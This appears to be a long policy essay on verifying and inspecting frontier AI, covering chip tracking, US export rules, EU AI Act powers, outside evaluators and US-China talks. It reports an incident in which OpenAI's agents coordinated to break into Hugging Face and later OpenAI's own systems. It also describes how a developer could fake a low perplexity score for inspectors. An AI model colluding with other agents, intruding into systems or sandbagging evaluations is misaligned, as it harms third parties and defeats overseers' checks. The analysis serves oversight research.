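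In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would help datacentre owners monitor their chips, including their location. Customers would install it themselves, and Nvidia said it could read data from a chip but not control it. This suggests that chips can be located if the customer cooperates. But a smuggler would not install the software, and a law on chip tracking would have to work against smugglers.

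In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The bill still needed the House's approval at that point.

### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 the American government said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy export rules. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location functions on exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and nobody published evidence that the H20 had either. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the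 H20.

The Chip Security Act had not changed a single chip by then. It was a two-month-old bill, and its existence was enough to make an American chip suspect. (China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the complaint may have been partly a pretext.)

The dispute shows how using a tool for export control can undermine its use for mutual inspection. The American bill covers chips that go to or move within foreign countries but not those that stay in the United States, so the information would flow one way. Supporters have been open about its purpose. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, the chairman of the House's China committee praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". If a similar device were later proposed to verify a fair agreement, a Chinese official would have good reason to ask what else it did. And a government that has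 called a location function a backdoor will find it awkward to require that function on its own chips. American officials avoided a similar problem in 1962 by taking care to say nothing that would make reconnaissance from space sound illegitimate.

Supporters of tracking expect routine use to have the opposite effect. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) wants location checks to become standard practice. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that the checks can protect privacy and that officials could approve more exports if they knew where the chips were going. This would give buyers some reason to like the checks.

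Nuclear history supports this view, since the IAEA took over many of the inspections that the United States first imposed as a condition of selling reactors. But the buyers were friendly countries that wanted American reactors and were allowed to have them. Routine checks may well make location reporting normal in Malaysia or the Gulf, where it comes with a supply of chips. They are much less likely to do so in China, because they are meant to stop China from getting the chips.

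### Visits attached to American exports

In October 2024 the Commerce Department offered foreign datacentres a quicker way to get American chips. An approved "validated end user" could receive them without a separate licence for each sale. The terms, published in the Federal Register (2024), resemble what an inspection agreement might contain:

- An applicant had to list its current and potential customers and describe its guards, network and computer security. Its government had to give the United States assurances about how the technology would be used.
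- Officials would consider whether the applicant agreed to on-site reviews by American representatives, and they could make such visits a condition of approval.
- Twice a year the datacentre had to report which chips it held, how it was using them and for whom. If asked, it had to let officials review the records on site.

The American government could suspend or revoke the status at any time. The status was optional, since a datacentre could still apply for ordinary licences. The department expected only about ten applications for it. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were not eligible.

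An older version of the same status does cover China, for factories and other businesses that use controlled American goods. The 2024 rule lists the Chinese toolmaker Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, first approved in 2013. Companies with this status must also let American officials review their export records on site.

American officials also visit other foreign buyers to check that they use controlled goods as promised. In China, these end-use checks need the commerce ministry's help, and the ministry had often delayed them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that it would put a buyer on a warning list if the buyer's government delayed a check for 60 days, and could move the buyer to a much stricter list after another 60. Cooperation improved, and in August 2023 the department took 27 Chinese companies and institutions off the warning list because it had been able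 to check them.

These visits show that China will let American officials inspect some things. But the buyers wanted goods they could not easily replace, and the officials saw only commercial customers, not the Chinese army. If Chinese companies could buy equally good chips at home, the threat of losing access to foreign ones would give them much less reason to accept visits.

The datacentre scheme formally existed for about two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. It also split the datacentre status into universal and national types. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, describes the national type in a notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind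 the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

The announcement was only a press release, though many people treated it as a repeal. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it a year later. The office found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule had never been repealed. The revised conditions for datacentres were therefore law for eighteen months, during which officials had promised not to enforce them.

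On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), from an investment newsletter, reports that the datacentre status was among the rescinded parts. If so, the on-site reviews ended with it, although nobody seems to have objected to the reviews in particular. The chip industry and several allies disliked the Diffusion Rule for other reasons.

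### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The new rule is aimed instead at Chinese companies that rent chips in someone else's datacentre. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, and Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that this requirement survived the enforcement pause. But those companies could still rent chips, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from doing so to get around the restrictions on shipping.

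Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a datacentre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,840, so the limit is

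12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

Running at 40% of their rated speed, those 760 chips would need about 26 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. The rule therefore applies to computing far smaller in scale than the largest training runs, and covers many ordinary cloud customers. Datacentres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

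Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States. Exporters that use this exception must report their shipments, and Gayed says the first monthly reporting cycle began on 1 December 2026. The public can comment until 19 January, so the details may change.

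The rule works mainly through permission to ship and what exporters know about their customers, whereas the 2024 scheme offered chips in exchange for openness. Officials could still write a site visit into an individual licence. Operators will now have to know who is using their chips and how many. Those records would be valuable to inspectors, but an operator with a profitable Chinese customer has a new reason to keep them vague.

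The US government has also allowed some chip sales to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register capped shipments of an approved chip at half the amount sold to American users, and required Chinese buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. The only physical check it required was testing by independent laboratories before the chips left the United States, which did not need China's consent.

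### What governments can demand from companies at home

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order gave officials no right to enter a datacentre or test a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

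The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk to the public, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through its normal interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

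American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe are subject to these powers, which makes the Commission the closest thing to a foreign inspector with legal authority over a leading American developer. Its powers are still narrower than an arms inspector's. The Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it may never cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The powers over general-purpose models also don't allow officials to enter a datacentre. The Commission could begin enforcing them only on 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to put them into practice.

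| Measure | What officials can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **US reporting duty, 2023** | Reports on large models and clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| **EU AI Act** | Documents, access to the model, possibly source code | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| **California's SB 53** | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
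| **Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Tests before release, with code and model parameters on request | Not law |

California's law also requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and it protects employees who report dangers. It does not require outside audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The developers had fought that bill hard, for several reasons besides the audits, and accepted its successor much more readily.

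The federal proposal is the only American measure in the table that would give officials access to a model as a condition of selling it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would put the Department of Energy in charge of the tests. The department already protects nuclear weapon secrets, which might reassure companies that their own secrets would be safe. Congress could instead loosen AI regulation, since President Trump has asked it to override state laws on AI.

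### Outside evaluators

Some companies have let outsiders test their models without being legally required to. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test its models before and after release. That November and December, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from each company. The testers had access to the models for a limited time but did not examine the companies' training records. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. The voluntary testing continued after the change of government, although the legal reporting duty did not.

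A more intrusive visit followed an accident in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were meant to be working separately on a cybersecurity test, but they coordinated to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited three researchers to examine what had happened. Two came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

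METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the researchers' access to OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit but invited them back when they raised questions about the data. They received more than 1,000 complete records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no fee but accepted credits, which it valued at about $400,000, to run OpenAI's models.

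OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, including the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation addressed seven agreed questions and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for fixing the problem. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own staff.

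OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased others. In return, METR could describe the terms of its access in general and say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without acknowledgment. METR said OpenAI had not. This protection is sensible because readers learn that a company has censored a report, even if they cannot learn what is missing.

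The relationship also put pressure on the researchers. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Air-accident investigators, by contrast, do not depend on companies to invite them.

METR has asked companies to make such work routine. According to The Decoder, it wants them to log incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers ideally conducting the investigations or at least reviewing them. OpenAI's willingness to extend the visit twice is encouraging, but nothing obliges it, or a competitor with more to hide, to do the same after the next incident.

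### Habits and revocable favours

Testing by government institutes is the closest thing AI has to routine inspection. It has continued for more than two years, on both sides of the Atlantic and under governments with very different views of regulation. A company could stop taking part at any time, but it would then have to explain why it was withholding its newest model after sharing earlier ones. End-use checks are older and more routine, but few concern AI, and China's cooperation with them depends on American trade pressure.

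The American legal permissions have been the easiest to end. One signature removed the reporting duty, and a press release suspended the revised terms for datacentres. The Chip Security Act would be harder to undo because only Congress could repeal it, but the Commerce Department could presumably replace audits with a weaker mechanism without anyone else's approval. Europe's powers look the most legally secure, because changing them requires the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. The Commission could still leave them unused, as the IAEA did with some of its powers for decades.

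These reversals are evidence against the premise that early acceptance lasts. They are weaker evidence about whether resistance grows with a technology's value, because the government did not say in either case that AI had become too valuable to inspect. Biden's reporting duty ended with the rest of his AI policy, and the datacentre reviews ended with a rule on import limits.

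## Inspection between the United States and China

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the texts they published on AI, neither government offered to let the other inspect anything.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity". China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that weeks later the US government had not issued a matching statement.

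The two governments had held one earlier dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the delegations, which consisted of generalist officials without technical knowledge of advanced models or authority over them.

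The July letter from AI company employees went further than either government had. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. They believed that companies were close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should be able to slow it down. IFP points out that their request for tools to do this is general enough to cover many policies, and the letter does not mention inspectors. The endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic still matter because companies can help defeat inspections, as drug companies did with inspections for biological weapons.

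IFP has turned the request into 23 recommendations. It wants a government-industry consortium to build prototypes and a fully verifiable datacentre, and it wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign computing without consent, and that Congress tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. Chinese officials would therefore see verification offered alongside measures to hold their country back.

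Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had proposed that the two presidents issue a joint statement on AI, but each government published its own text. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November. The White House's passage, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

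Neither passage mentions verification or inspection, nor does the rest of the Chinese list. The passages also leave the new channel largely undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Officials had earlier discussed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Nobody has said whether an event like the July break-in at Hugging Face would qualify. If one government reported an incident, the other would have no agreed way to check the report.

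The closest either government has come to discussing verification is a 10 November speech by Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who has led the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Inspectors could one day use such methods, but exchanging them would not let either country test the other's models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

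The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together. Trump told the wider meeting of Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

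The following day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would also be extremely hard to verify. Someone watching a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer approved it, and the software and records that could show this are among an army's most closely guarded secrets.

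Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved after Shenzhen, and the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies that same week. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The joint paper of 24 November

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a team of twelve that included American, British and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the United States and China might verify commitments about advanced AI. They draw on past cooperation between the two countries to consider what is possible, and think verification could let the two governments cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks.

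Governments would first have to turn goals such as Xi's wish to keep AI under human control into "concrete, checkable claims". A promise to announce any training run above 10²⁷ operations a month in advance would qualify, because inspectors could compare the announcements with how the chips had been used.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification, which they regard as complementary. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on examination by people and institutions, proof-based verification on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure-based verification on monitoring of chips and datacentres.

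The approaches could complement one another. If a developer claimed to have tested its new model for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing it, auditors could read the test records and repeat some of the tests. Cryptographic evidence could show that the model the auditors tested was the one the developer released. Monitoring at the datacentre could help rule out a second, undeclared model.

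Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. The paper commits neither government to anything. Chinese scholars would probably not have put their names to it if their government considered the subject off limits, but admitting inspectors would be a much larger step than tolerating a paper.

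### Proof and sovereignty

Some Chinese experts argue openly for verification. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) points out that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections because neither side trusted the other. Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests on models and computers to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Outsiders would check these records without seeing the model's parameters or trade secrets.

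Dong also criticizes the United States, where American institutions write the safety standards for American products and some of the same vocabulary is used to justify export controls. In Dong's view, an evaluation system built around closed American models serves the companies that make them, so Dong insists that the two sides design verification together. Dong mentions on-site inspection only as a Cold War example and does not propose sending foreigners into Chinese datacentres.

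Official statements put more weight on sovereignty. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports how the foreign minister, Wang Yi, defined the "respect, fairness and reciprocity" that the two presidents had agreed on at the September summit. He said respect includes accepting each country's social system and core interests, fairness rules out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and reciprocity means neither side stands above the other. Wang was describing relations in general. Applied to AI, these principles would exclude a system in which American inspectors visited China but Chinese inspectors never visited California, though not one with equal inspections. They would also be hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that American labs must keep their lead.

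China has dropped a sovereignty objection to American inspectors before. For years it refused to let an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly to protect state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually force those companies off American exchanges if China kept refusing. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors examined audit records in Hong Kong that autumn. In December the regulator announced that it had full access for the first time.

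The dispute over audits is evidence that a Chinese refusal need not be permanent. But China gave way because its companies would otherwise have lost access to American investors, and the inspectors examined financial accounts rather than military secrets. The United States has less leverage of this kind over AI because it is already withholding its best chips. Chinese suspicion of American motives is also strong. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

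### What capability limits would require

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text:

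perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better.

This would appeal to an inspector because the answer is a single number. The inspector could bring a secret text, have the host run the model on it inside a sealed machine, and leave with only the score, so very little would be exposed.

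Cheating would be easy, however, unless inspectors could also confirm which model was in the machine. Companies usually want high scores on tests, but under a limit they would want to look less capable. A company could add a few lines of code that halved the probability of every correct token and spread the remainder over wrong ones. This would double the perplexity, from 8 to 16, and the company could remove the code as soon as the inspectors left. To enforce a limit on perplexity, inspectors would therefore need to be able to match the tested model to the one in use and look for undeclared models.

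Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If Kaplan is right, inspectors would also have to examine that later training, and perhaps test the finished model on real tasks, and both would show them more of how the company works.

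Both companies have now published data on this measure, which amounts to an exchange of declarations between competitors. Outsiders have no agreed way to check either company's figures, and neither company can make commitments on behalf of a Chinese developer.

### Possible first steps

Even governments that wanted inspections would struggle to find inspectors. The US government's largest group of model testers works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has no regulatory power. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director in April 2026, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. China has several ministries with an interest in AI but no body clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. Asia Society argues that under these conditions the leaders'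 support produces little more than a channel for talking.

Several steps would be possible without a full inspection system:

| First step | Closest precedent | Exposure cost | What acceptance would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchanged declarations** | Data exchanged under the 1987 missile treaty | Low for sites that satellites can already see | A government will make statements that its rival could contradict |
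| **Joint trial inspections at a volunteer site** | Nuclear test measurements in 1988 | Low at a site built for the purpose, high at a working one | Officials can host rivals, though not yet near secrets |
| **Shared development of tools** | Group of Scientific Experts | Moderate, since both sides learn the tools' weaknesses | Both governments want to be able to verify a deal later |
| **Pledge not to interfere with remote monitoring** | 1972 missile agreements | Very low for satellites, much higher if it covers hacking | Each accepts observation from outside |

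**Declarations** could begin with every datacentre that uses more than 100 megawatts. Based on the ratio of power to computing in OpenAI's datacentres, a site of that size holds the equivalent of about 90,000 H100 chips. This is slightly more than a developer would need to repeat the training of Grok 4 in 90 days. Each government could compare the other's list with its satellite photographs. Being caught in an omission would embarrass a government, so the rival would learn something even from an incomplete list.

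The two governments could also declare broader facts about AI progress. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry-wide technical figures, so publishing them is unlikely to help either side. That argument does not apply to the details of a particular company's research.

After an accident, a declaration might lead to a joint review. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adding consultation after incidents to the new talks, modeled on the meetings the two countries' armed forces hold about encounters at sea. This would give the September channel some of the substance it lacks, but the government reporting the incident would still choose what to reveal.

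**Trial inspections** have an encouraging precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with their own instruments. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests but had not yet ratified it, partly because of doubts about verification. They ratified it in 1990 after agreeing on new verification rules. The experiment came late in the technology's life, but before either side had a working right to measure the other's tests.

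An AI version could use a university cluster in each country, or IFP's proposed datacentre and a Chinese counterpart. The hosts might secretly remove some chips or run a forbidden training job, and the visiting team would try to detect it. Both sides would learn how often inspectors miss cheating and how often they accuse an honest host. The chemical industry's trial inspections were useful for similar reasons, but they took place in working factories with real secrets. A cluster without such secrets would be more like a base in Antarctica, so a successful trial there would be little evidence of whether OpenAI or DeepSeek would admit inspectors.

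**Developing tools together** would address Dong's complaint about American standards. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. (Two of them also worked on the November paper.) The main danger is political. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together in the 1990s on arms control and on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, but the programme collapsed at the end of the decade, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

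**A pledge not to interfere with remote monitoring** would be the easiest step, because China and the United States already photograph each other's datacentres from space. The two governments would have to define it narrowly, because IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring foreign computing, and neither country would promise to leave the other's hackers alone. The 1972 pledge also protected the monitoring of particular weapons limits. AI has no comparable limit, so it would be unclear which observations the pledge covered or what counted as concealment.

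Declarations and trial inspections would work best together, since inspectors could practise checking a real declaration. None of these steps would show that a government was ready to open its most valuable sites. To show that, each country would have to admit the other's inspectors to at least one commercial datacentre where a leading company was doing work it cared about.

### Objections to starting early

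Early talks could serve as cover for spying. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defend the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could quote those officials as a reason not to send anyone to the talks.

Both sides can gain the same benefit, though, and permission for a named visit does not legitimize other intelligence work. Daley proposes a stricter safeguard called "filterability", under which the host should be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected and what the inspectors kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore unrelated secrets. But Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state, and it cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the results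 with what they learn elsewhere.

A weak first agreement might also become permanent. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that how much checking is enough is never a purely technical question, because politicians decide how much risk to accept. Once a government has called an exchange of lists adequate, its officials have a reason to defend that judgement, and companies can cite it to resist anything stricter. Nuclear inspectors worked within limits set in 1971 for two decades, until Iraq's secret programme discredited those limits.

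Negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what would trigger closer inspection. For example, an agreement might begin with declarations and add site visits once AI systems did most of a company's research without human direction. IFP suggests a similar approach to slowing AI research, with restrictions that apply only when automation passes a defined threshold. Governments may find a distant obligation easier to accept than an immediate one. They could still refuse closer inspection when the time came, but doing so would break the agreement.

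Talks can also become a substitute for action. Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one or two years to produce even a loose set of technical exchanges and modest confidence-building measures. Opponents of inspection can prolong the talks by asking for more research. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but they assumed the conditions that made it easiest and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

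Neither government has proposed a stronger agreement, so there is currently little for the talks to delay, though a serious accident could quickly change that. Daley proposes that technical teams work in short cycles and revise their methods as AI changes, starting with parallel or unofficial exercises if governments are not ready. After such an accident, two governments that had already rehearsed a visit would have procedures to use and would know which of their secrets those procedures failed to protect.
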